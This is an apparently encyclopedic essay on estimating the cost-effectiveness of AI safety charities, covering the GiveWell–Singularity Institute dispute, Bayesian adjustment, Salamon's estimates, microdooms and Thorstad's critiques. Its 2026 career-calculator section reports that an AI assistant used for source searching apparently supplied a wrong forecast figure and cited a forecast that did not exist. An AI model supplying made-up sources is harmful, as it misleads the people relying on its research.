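# Whether the cost-effectiveness of an AI safety charity can be estimated

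## What is being estimated, and how the dispute began

A charity's cost-effectiveness is the good that an extra dollar does there, measured in a stated unit such as lives saved. Donors who want to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum compare charities on this measure, and for some charities they have evidence to use. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, fights malaria with insecticide-treated bednets. In late 2011 GiveWell, which rates charities for donors, named it one of the two best among the hundreds it had examined (GiveWell 2011). Researchers have tested such nets in trials, so claims about their effects can be checked against the results. When GiveWell reviewed its estimate of the cost per life saved, it noticed that child mortality had fallen since the trials and concluded that this might call for a fairly small adjustment.

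Nobody can run a trial of that kind on a charity that works to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because the catastrophe has not happened and there is no second world without the charity to compare with ours. The case for these charities rests instead on the size of the claimed benefit. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future, so even a small cut in such a risk would, on paper, save a great many lives. Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, compared rough figures of about $1,000 per life saved for international aid and eight lives saved per dollar for research on AI risk. The second figure came from a talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Donors have to decide how far to believe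 that AI risk research is some 8,000 times more cost-effective, a ratio that counts only people who are already alive.

### Expected value, prior and posterior

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Kaas explained the dispute with an invented charity, the Center for Inventing Metawidgets. Before any research, a donor thinks there is a 0.4999 probability that metawidgets don't exist, in which case a donation returns 0; a 0.5 probability that they have some ordinary use, such as repairing printers, and it returns 1; and a 0.0001 probability that they do something extraordinary, such as curing lung cancer, and it returns 100. The expected value is 0 + 0.5 + 0.01, or 0.51, and the ordinary use contributes 50 times as much to it as the extraordinary one.

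Those three probabilities are the donor's prior, the probabilities held before seeing a particular estimate. Somebody then analyses metawidgets, using a method that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. The result is 100.

To use that result, the donor needs its likelihood, which is how probable the result would be under each possible true return. If the true return is 100, the analysis gives 100 with probability 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. If the true return is 0 or 1, the analysis can give 100 only through a random pick, so the probability is 1/6. The donor multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the three products so that they add to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, which take the estimate into account.

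| True return | Prior | Contribution before | Likelihood of the result 100 | Posterior | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4999 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.49975 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1/6 | 0.49985 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.00040 | 0.04 |

The extreme return is now four times as probable as before but still adds little to the expected value, which has risen from 0.51 to 0.54. The ratio of the two contributions has gone from 50:1 to 50:4. A donor who took the analysis literally would have estimated 100, about 185 times the expected value.

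This result is easy to reverse. If three independent analyses all gave 100, they would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the extreme return would then contribute more than the modest one. The extreme return would also have dominated, before anyone did any research, if the donor had started with a prior of one in a hundred for the cancer cure instead of one in ten thousand. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the table, doesn't determine which prior is right, and much of the dispute is about that. As Kaas noted, the prior in the real dispute is usually a prior over charities, which describes how many charities do a little good per dollar and how many do a lot, rather than describing one particular charity. Treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with such a prior is called a Bayesian adjustment.

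### The exchange from 2010 to 2011

Kaas was answering a critic, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell. The charity, the Singularity Institute, was small. According to notes Karnofsky (2011) took in an interview with its staff in February 2011, it spent around $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, $250,000 of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff believed that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue its goals too powerfully for anyone to stop it, so somebody had to work out in advance how to give it goals that suit humanity. They called a machine with such goals "Friendly AI".

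Karnofsky had first written about the Institute the year before. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post about the Institute's annual conference, he said that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked whether, at least for those who value total utility, even the best charity for people alive today could match one that achieved a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the point taken literally, but objected to the jump from there to supporting any actual charity. He called the arguments he kept hearing "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. His complaint is fair, because an argument that works equally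 well for every organisation with a big enough goal cannot help anyone choose among them.

By the February interview, he agreed with the Institute that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one, if it came first, would do astronomical good. But he doubted the team because he saw few patents, publications or marketable inventions. He thought that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce some in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff answered that spreading knowledge useful for building general AI might be dangerous. They also told him that they had no immediate plans for more funding, which is important to a donor asking what an additional dollar would do.

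The Institute cited one of its donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, as an impressive supporter, so Karnofsky arranged to talk to him. They spoke by telephone on 10 May and then exchanged emails for six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn put the probability that humanity would die in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to a terminal illness, in which one tries whatever might help. Karnofsky thought building safety tools at that stage was like designing Facebook before the Internet, while Tallinn thought it was like defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one from what anyone expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

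Karnofsky published the general form of his doubts on 18 August in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by explicit estimates, meaning expected values computed from a written formula, when many of the inputs are guesses. One of his examples was the claim that charities working against human extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He illustrated the general problem with someone who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. The formula ranks the research higher because it has no term for how little evidence supports the guess. Amodei worked out the mathematics of a correction that moves an estimate towards the prior, and moves it further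 the rougher the estimate is.

In November, Karnofsky argued in a second GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, that where information is poor, a donor does better to examine a charity from many angles than to refine the formula. He likened this to investigative journalism. By then, GiveWell preferred charities whose estimated cost-effectiveness exceeded a certain level, but did not use the estimates to distinguish between charities above that level.

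### The 2012 critique and the replies

Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was specifically about the Institute, unlike the two 2011 posts. It appeared on 11 May 2012 on Less Wrong, a forum popular with the Institute's supporters, and made three objections to the Institute's plans, none of which depends on statistics.

Karnofsky first supposed that the Institute had built a vastly powerful machine, with a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people alive had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He then complained that the Institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, and a tool, which works out the best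 action and displays it. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like that by default, and to be much safer as a result. Finally, he thought that the Institute's picture of the future depended on too many things going one particular way. Specialised AI might change the world first and make any theory written in 2012 useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He added that if the work had any effect, it would probably raise the risk.

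The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Karnofsky found its arguments and endorsements weak, and had seen no statement from Thiel that agreed with its specific views. It set itself few measurable goals. Its staff and supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, but he found no compelling evidence of this, and they spent much of their time on things other than AI or AI theory. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080. He also warned that people who try to guess how well an unproven group will do are biased, because the organisations that come to mind are the ones whose accomplishments they have heard of, and those are better than most.

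These criticisms affect the estimate, though not through a prior over charities. If Karnofsky was right, anyone calculating the Institute's expected value should use a much lower probability that the research will matter, and a lower probability that this team will do it well. An organisation can fix its bookkeeping in a year, and the Institute had started to. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, accepted most of the organisational criticism. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he listed a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and three or four people who now checked the bank accounts. He claimed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of functioning. Changes like these could not resolve the objections about AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, answered the objection about tools in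 June 2012, and Muehlhauser replied to the whole critique in July.

Kaas took up the statistical argument only in 2013, with funding from MIRI. He said the project was first described to him as turning the comments on Karnofsky's post into a response, or into whatever synthesis he thought accurate, and he thanked Karnofsky for feedback. The funding is relevant, but Kaas laid out his reasoning in full, and Karnofsky replied to it in detail.

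### Three questions in one dispute

People in this exchange often argued about one question while answering another. The most basic question is whether anyone can form a meaningful number at all, and this is roughly where Karnofsky and Tallinn got stuck. Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as a chain of claims: the first general AI would be a tool like Google Maps, *and* it would have no side effects, *and* nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn thought Karnofsky must be giving the whole chain at least 99%. His own figure was under 10% because of the "ANDs" alone, and probably under 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position, and that they differed over philosophy, including how to quantify uncertainty. He had already said that putting a number on something he had very little sense of could make his meaning less clear. Tallinn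 answered that there is only one mathematically correct way of dealing with uncertainty. He was right about the rules for combining probabilities, but people still have to estimate the probabilities they combine.

Even when an estimate exists, people can agree that it should be corrected and still differ enormously over how much. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities to donors, commented on the first GiveWell post that his organisation already shifted its estimates towards a prior, and shifted them further when the evidence was weak. Karnofsky was not convinced that he and Ord agreed, because as far as he could see, Giving What We Can ranked its charities in exactly the order of the raw published estimates.

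Whether to act on the corrected number is a separate question. Ord thought the post had confused the goal of maximising expected value, which he found uncontroversial, with the way people calculate it. Amodei took the post to mean that maximising expected value is fine as a goal, but that writing out every probability and payoff is very often misleading as a method. GiveWell also raised a problem of incentives. If most donors simply followed the highest estimate, charities would have a strong incentive to hide any detail that might lower theirs. A donor can also be persuaded of a cause without funding the organisation that works on it. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky suggested that donors set on reducing existential risk put their money into a fund for later grants and wait for a better option.

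As that advice implies, Karnofsky did not think a sceptical prior ruled out the whole field. He called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further. He rejected the argument that any chance of success, however small, is enough when the stakes are this high (a form of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging), and the Institute's staff had told him in the 2011 interview that they rejected it too. In a comment on the post whose title seems to contradict him, he wrote that he agreed with the title "and always have". Kaas conceded in the same comments that Karnofsky had only ever opposed "if there's even a chance" arguments, though he thought many readers had taken the posts to go further. Karnofsky said they might still disagree about how strong a case an existential-risk charity has to make, and probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made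 one.

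## How an estimate for an AI safety charity is put together

Anyone who thinks an AI safety charity is unusually cost-effective has to turn that belief into a calculation at some point, and most of the published calculations multiply the same few factors:

cost-effectiveness = (probability of catastrophe × share of it the work could remove × chance that this money makes the difference × what is at stake) ÷ cost

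Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, that good research could remove a tenth of that, and that a $1 million grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the research succeed. The grant then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the grant saves an expected 80,000 lives, at $12.50 each.

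The evidence for these factors varies a lot. Costs come from accounts. The stakes come from a population count if the donor cares only about people alive today, but including future generations can make them far larger. The probability of catastrophe comes only from people's judgements. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records on real-world prediction questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and 80 domain experts put it at 3%. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Attendees at an AI safety summit gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. People disagree about whether such answers measure anything.

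There is even less evidence for the two middle factors, because nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes. These factors may also matter more to donors. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* wrote that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Another commenter agreed, and said people should focus on this chance rather than on the chance of doom.

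### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon presented her calculation in the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". A Less Wrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists her four probabilities. She gave 80% to the arrival of AI before humanity dies out some other way, 80% to AI killing us if it arrives without safeguards, 40% to our managing to build the safeguards, and 30% to current work being what saves us. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

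0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768, or about 7.7%

This product, 7.7%, is Salamon's estimate of the chance that current work prevents AI from killing us. Her figures put the chance that AI arrives and would kill us without safeguards at 64%. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the Summit live, instead reported that "the risk from A.I." was 7% and guessed that Salamon meant the chance of the world ending.

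Multiplying it by the 7 billion people then alive gives about 540 million expected lives. She then had to divide by a cost to get lives per dollar. Neither report of the talk gives that cost, but if she spread the benefit evenly over the money, eight lives per dollar implies a total of about $67 million. That would have funded the Singularity Institute for more than 130 years at its 2011 budget of around $500,000, so it looks more like the cost of a whole research effort than of anything a single donor was going to fund.

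Commenters on the Singularity Institute's 2011 fundraising appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, again discussed the estimate of eight lives per dollar. One translated it into a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction per dollar, or roughly 1 in 2,000 for doubling the organisation's budget for a year, and said this didn't sound obviously crazy. Another said the estimate was in line with their own, and doubted that any credible procedure could give an answer ten times lower. A third, who had skimmed the talk, thought the inputs were quite high and "entirely unjustified in the presentation".

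Before looking through a video, apparently of Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky promised in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* to disown its argument if it implied no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. Her 7.7% estimate for the whole effort is about 150 times that threshold, but the estimate for doubling the Institute's budget for a year is right at it. Whether the argument passes his test therefore depends on whether one considers the whole effort or a year's donations.

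The 30% is the factor most closely tied to the Institute, and it gave critics the most grounds for objection. One commenter on the appeal guessed that research on existential risk could lower the total risk by only about 1% even with unlimited funding, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.7%. The reply was that nobody should be 97% confident that we have so little control over the future. That is reasonable, but doubting that something is impossible does not justify a 30% chance that current work will achieve it.

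The Less Wrong post raised the more specific problem that the estimate depends on which kind of AI arrives. Its author accepted Salamon's four figures for a world in which intelligence is conceptually clean, but gave that world only a 20% chance, which cuts her result to 1.4%. The author gave a 60% chance to a messier kind of AI, which its own designers could not fully analyse. For that world, the author replaced Salamon's figures with 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which gave about 1.8% after weighting. A donor to the Institute could not add the two results, because the Institute was working on clean AI, and discouraging work on the messy kind might make things worse if that kind arrived. Multiplying probabilities cannot represent a harmful effect, because a probability cannot be negative.

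### Asteroids, where there is a base rate

Asteroid tracking also protects people from extinction, and the probability of catastrophe comes from how often large impacts happen. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas used a rate of one impact per hundred million years for asteroids like the one associated with the dinosaurs' extinction, which gives one in a million per century. He assumed that every such impact would wipe us out and smaller ones would kill nobody. Removing the risk for a century would then save about 7,000 present lives, which he rounded up to 10,000. In the preceding decade, a set of programmes had ruled out an imminent impact of that size for roughly $100 million, so each life saved cost about $10,000.

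That leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid if the search had found one heading for Earth. Kaas also calculated that, with a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, even a $100 trillion deflection would add only $100 million to the expected cost.

Salamon's estimate is about 80,000 times better than Kaas's estimate for the asteroid search, and almost all of the difference comes from the probability of catastrophe. Salamon puts this at 64%, which is 640,000 times the asteroid figure, but hers is based on opinion and the asteroid figure on a base rate. Her other two probabilities multiply to 12%, which reduces the advantage because Kaas treated the asteroid search as having done the whole job.

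If a donor replaces Salamon's 64% with the superforecasters' 0.38% and keeps the rest of her chain, the estimate falls to about 0.05 lives per dollar, or $21 per life, still well below the $1,000 per life that Kaas used for international aid. The replacement is rough because the forecasters have presumably allowed for the safety work they expect, while Salamon's figure is for a world without safeguards. The formula requires the risk that would remain without the donation, which surveys rarely measure.

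### How errors build up

If Salamon's four probabilities and the implied cost are each wrong by a factor of three, and all five errors lower the answer, they lower it by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

| Factor | All errors unfavourable | Salamon's chain | All errors favourable, up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 27% | 80% | 100% |
| It kills us without safeguards | 27% | 80% | 100% |
| Safeguards succeed | 13% | 40% | 100% |
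| Current work is the reason | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Product | 0.095% | 7.7% | 90% |
| Cost | $202 million | $67 million | $22 million |
| Lives per dollar | 0.03 | 8 | 280 |

Five independent errors, each typically a factor of three, partly cancel and combine into an error of about a factor of 12. But these errors probably aren't independent. Somebody who overrates the power of future AI is likely to overrate both the chance that it arrives and the chance that it kills us. The errors are also lopsided. Salamon's 7.7% can be too low by a factor of 13 at most, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it can be too high by any factor.

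Even in the worst column, saving a life costs about $30. Moderate errors in the listed factors are therefore not enough to make the charity less cost-effective than international aid. To show that it is, a sceptic would have to find a much larger error or a step missing from the chain.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* presents a model that was brainstormed in an evening at the Institute's Rationality Minicamp and is missing steps. It assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the key insight behind advanced AI, and that humanity will survive if that researcher takes safety seriously. The author put the current risk at 10%, guessed that a hundred good papers would win over 30% of researchers, and priced each paper at $100,000. The papers would therefore cost $10 million in total, and each dollar would lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000,000,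 or three in a billion. The post converts this to a little over two lives saved per dollar, but with 7 billion people the correct figure is 21, about ten times higher.

The author was suspicious of such a good result, but wrote that promoting safety would remain an extraordinarily good deal unless there was a further penalty of at least 1,000, "and I can't find one". Readers identified problems that would account for a good part of that penalty. Yudkowsky objected that caring about safety doesn't enable anyone to build a safe AI. He argued that a researcher who heeded the warning would have to start again on a harder problem or give up, and the next researcher would then build the dangerous version. He thought academic persuasion would only delay this a little.

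Another commenter divided the estimate by 10 because delaying the first researcher helps only until somebody else has the same idea, and by another 30 because most of the people the papers persuaded would believe in safety without managing to act on it effectively. This reduces the estimate from 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or about $14 per life. A further comment pointed out that competition makes reckless teams more likely to finish first, so drawing the winner at random had also made the estimate too favorable. One reader asked why the risk should be 10% when 0.000001% was just as easy to write down. With that risk, the original estimate becomes about $480,000 per life, and wells in Africa save lives for less. The reader didn't justify this number any better than the author had justified 10%.

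The estimate depends partly on how many steps the modeller chooses to include. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, noticed that splitting AI risk into a series of steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had done, tends to produce lower estimates. This could be a bias in the method, or it could mean that a catastrophe does need several things to go wrong together. Adding steps to either the path to catastrophe or the path to preventing it makes a charity look less valuable. The Minicamp model had hardly any steps on the path to prevention.

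Some critics think the calculation depends on a made-up number. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes one who imagined that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the probability of AI killing us by 10⁻¹⁷, or perhaps by only 10⁻⁶⁵. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, the donation is excellent in the first case and pointless in the second. The example shows how much the result depends on the exponent. But on Salamon's figures, $1,000 buys a reduction of about 10⁻⁶, which is 11 orders of magnitude larger than even the critic's higher figure. Anyone who rejects her estimate on those grounds has to say which of her factors is wrong by that much.

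Donors who have already decided to fund AI safety have to guess fewer numbers, because the probability of catastrophe and the stakes are the same for every organisation they compare. A commenter on the Institute's 2011 appeal guessed that the Institute's approach had a 0.1% chance of cutting the risk by nine-tenths, and that working with ordinary AI researchers had a 30% chance of cutting it by one-tenth. On those figures, the expected reduction in risk from working with ordinary researchers is about 33 times as large, whether the risk is 1% or 80%.

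### The next dollar

Dividing a total benefit by a total cost gives the average effect of a dollar. A donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is what one more dollar would add. This is usually smaller because people tend to do the most useful work first. For example, Kaas said that future asteroid programmes would probably be less effective than past ones. After a search has ruled out most of the large asteroids, there are fewer left to find.

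A commenter on Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) explained the same problem for researchers. The chance that 500 people avert a disaster is probably much more than half the chance that 1,000 people would, so the second 500 add less than the first. The commenter suggested assuming that risk falls by a fixed amount each time total research effort doubles. If each doubling lowers the risk by one percentage point, growing from 500 people to 1,000 lowers it by 0.002 percentage points per new person, and growing from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by only 0.001. In a field that has grown from one person to a thousand on this pattern, the average contribution is about seven times the marginal one, so an estimate that uses the average by mistake is too high by that factor.

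An estimate also depends on what would have happened anyway. If somebody equally good would have taken the job, or another donor would have paid for the project, the new person or the new money has changed very little. This is called replaceability. The Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal offered to match donations dollar for dollar, and one reader asked what the matching donors would do with their money otherwise. If they were going to give it to the Institute in any case, a matched dollar brings in only one extra dollar, not two. One matching donor answered with a "totally non-binding plan" for $1,100, which was to donate the matched share and spend anything left over on a party. Under that plan, at least this donor's contribution would depend on how much others gave.

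### Microdooms

Later estimates often use a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. People can use it to compare projects even if they disagree widely about how many people will live in the future.

Someone on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, used the unit to model what one more person in AI safety achieves. The author warned that the models were "extremely naive and simple" and assumed a risk from AI of more than 20%.

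The first model assumes that a workforce of ideal size would remove 20 percentage points of risk and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. A current field of 350 and an ideal one of 100,000 would give about this result, because 0.2 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) is about 50 in a million. The second model is linear. Growth from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk, so each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. In the third, the existing 350 people already remove 10 points together, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, which is higher than the figure at the 90th percentile. That mean is an average for people already in the field, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the next person to join.

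The author concluded that every model gives at least one microdoom per person. But each model assumes that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. If growth to 10,000 people removed only a tenth of a percentage point, the straight-line model would give a tenth of a microdoom per person.

With 8 billion people alive, a microdoom is worth 8,000 present lives. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor who counts only present people should be willing to pay up to about $40 million for a microdoom. The earlier estimates can also be converted into microdooms. The table assumes that a career costs $100,000 a year for thirty years.

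| Estimate | Dollars per microdoom |
|---|---|
| Minicamp model in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | $330 |
| Salamon's eight lives per dollar | $875 |
| Minicamp model after the commenter's two corrections | $100,000 |
| One more career, at 49 or 10 microdooms | $61,000 or $300,000 |
| Break-even with saving lives at $5,000 each | $40 million |
| Asteroid search, using Kaas's figures | $100 million |

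All of the AI estimates are well below the break-even price, while the asteroid search, which has the best evidence in the table, is above it. The AI estimates also differ from one another by a factor of about 900, partly because they cover different periods. One reader of the microdoom models noted that two people can agree on how much some work lowers the risk over a given period and still disagree a hundredfold about microdooms, if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

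### A career calculation from 2026

Several people have built tools that let users choose their own inputs. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* presented one that estimates the probability that joining the research community would avert an existential catastrophe. In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built another while deciding whether to work in AI safety or start a company and donate the profits. It expresses the value of a safety career as the size of the donation to GiveWell's top charities that would do as much good. The student wanted a sceptical estimate and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the calculation and the search for sources.

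| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe this century | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Relative cut in risk per doubling of research effort | 5% | A suggestion in a forum comment |
| The student's share of the effort | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | Norwegian data on academic output |
| Chance that nobody equally good would fill the job | 30% | The student's judgement |
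| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates, with discounts for other extinction risks and for recovery |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $5,400 | $4,000, adjusted for AI timelines |

The last adjustment accounts for AI's effect on the value of a donation. If advanced AI arrives soon and goes well, it would probably have saved the child whom the donation saved, and if it goes badly, the child dies a few years later. The student would graduate in 2029 and expected to work for 3.6 years before AI ended the career, whether AI went well or badly. The result was $13.6 million for the career. Matching that with steady donations would take about $5.1 million a year, because later donations count for less.

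Multiplying the inputs in the table gives only about $9 million. In a later comment, the student described the effect of each doubling as 7% instead of 5%, which raises the result to about $12.5 million, much closer to the published one. The assumed stakes affect the result more, since counting only the 8 billion people now alive would reduce $13.6 million to about $1.2 million.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, not 0.75%, and that the January 2026 forecast the student cited for AI timelines did not exist. The student didn't know where the 0.75% came from, thought it had probably gone unchecked during the search with Claude, and warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong too. The student now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would make the result about 33 times larger,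 and using the superforecasters' 0.38% would halve it.

Correcting the forecast does not improve the two inputs in the middle of the chain. The student admitted having to make up the effect of each doubling, because nobody has measured it. The 30% for replaceability was also a guess, though some related evidence existed. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had reported that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in research was growing only 1.25-fold. The student took this as a sign that a newcomer is not fully replaceable. It could just as well mean that more applicants are competing for each job, in which case somebody else would usually take the job if the newcomer did not.

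Readers' main complaint was that the calculator assumed safety research could only help. One reader argued that much past work had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which reduces the expected benefit by a fifth. At even odds, the expected benefit would be zero, whatever the other inputs. The reader who had raised the problem was not sure about adding the term, and advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain how earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

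## How much is at stake if humanity dies out

Most of the estimates so far counted only the 8 billion people now alive, which makes a microdoom worth 8,000 lives. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. A donor who counts those people has to guess how long humanity will last, how far it will spread, and whether conscious computer programs would count as people.

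In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what he considered a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity survives. He assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, that each would live a hundred years, and that there would be no space settlements or digital minds. On this estimate, lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save an expected 100 million lives.

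*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. The shortest lasts a million years, roughly how long a mammalian species survives.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
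| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The last figure is about 10³⁵ times the present population. The largest scenarios also account for most of any average, since a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with ordinary humans adds 10³² expected lives. Whether decisions should depend on such small probabilities is a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill used 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeated their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust the space scenarios.

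They then assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, which comes to ten microdooms. On their main estimate of how many lives are at stake, $100 would save a trillion lives. It would save a million if 10¹⁸ lives are at stake and 100 if 10¹⁴ are. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. If only people now alive count, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets. These inputs are far more cautious than Salamon's, and with them the case for AI safety depends on counting people who have not yet been born.

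### Later centuries are risky too

Thorstad (2023) argued in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like these exaggerate the benefit by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's multiplication assumes that humanity will last the full billion years if it avoids extinction now, but it could die out in any later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century. Toby Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. People alive today might lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

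Thorstad worked out the consequences in another paper, *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that comes from Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

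At 20% risk per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

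The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. When *r* is high, the cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future that survivors can expect is shorter in the same proportion. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century whether it starts at 20% or at 2%, and making this century completely safe is worth at most *v*.

With ten billion lives in a century, a 10% cut in extinction risk is worth a billion lives. If the risk is 20% per century, the same cut would save an expected 160 million of the people now alive. Counting everyone who could ever live therefore makes the benefit about six times as large, rather than trillions of times. A microdoom is worth 50,000 lives if the risk is 20% per century and a million lives if it is 1%, so donors who are more pessimistic about the total risk should value a microdoom less.

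Thorstad tried several changes that might restore the enormous values. In one, the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so the hundredth is worth 10,000 times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk per century is 20%, and about 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%. In another, value doesn't grow, but the risk in every century is cut by 10%. That cut is worth only five-ninths of *v* when the risk is 20%.

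A charity that works on one danger leaves the others in place. Thorstad's example was Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the spending would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. It rose to between $35,000 and $100,000 when he assumed that the spending lowered the risk only in this century. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100. Estimates for an AI safety charity have the same problem, because people it saves from AI could still die in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

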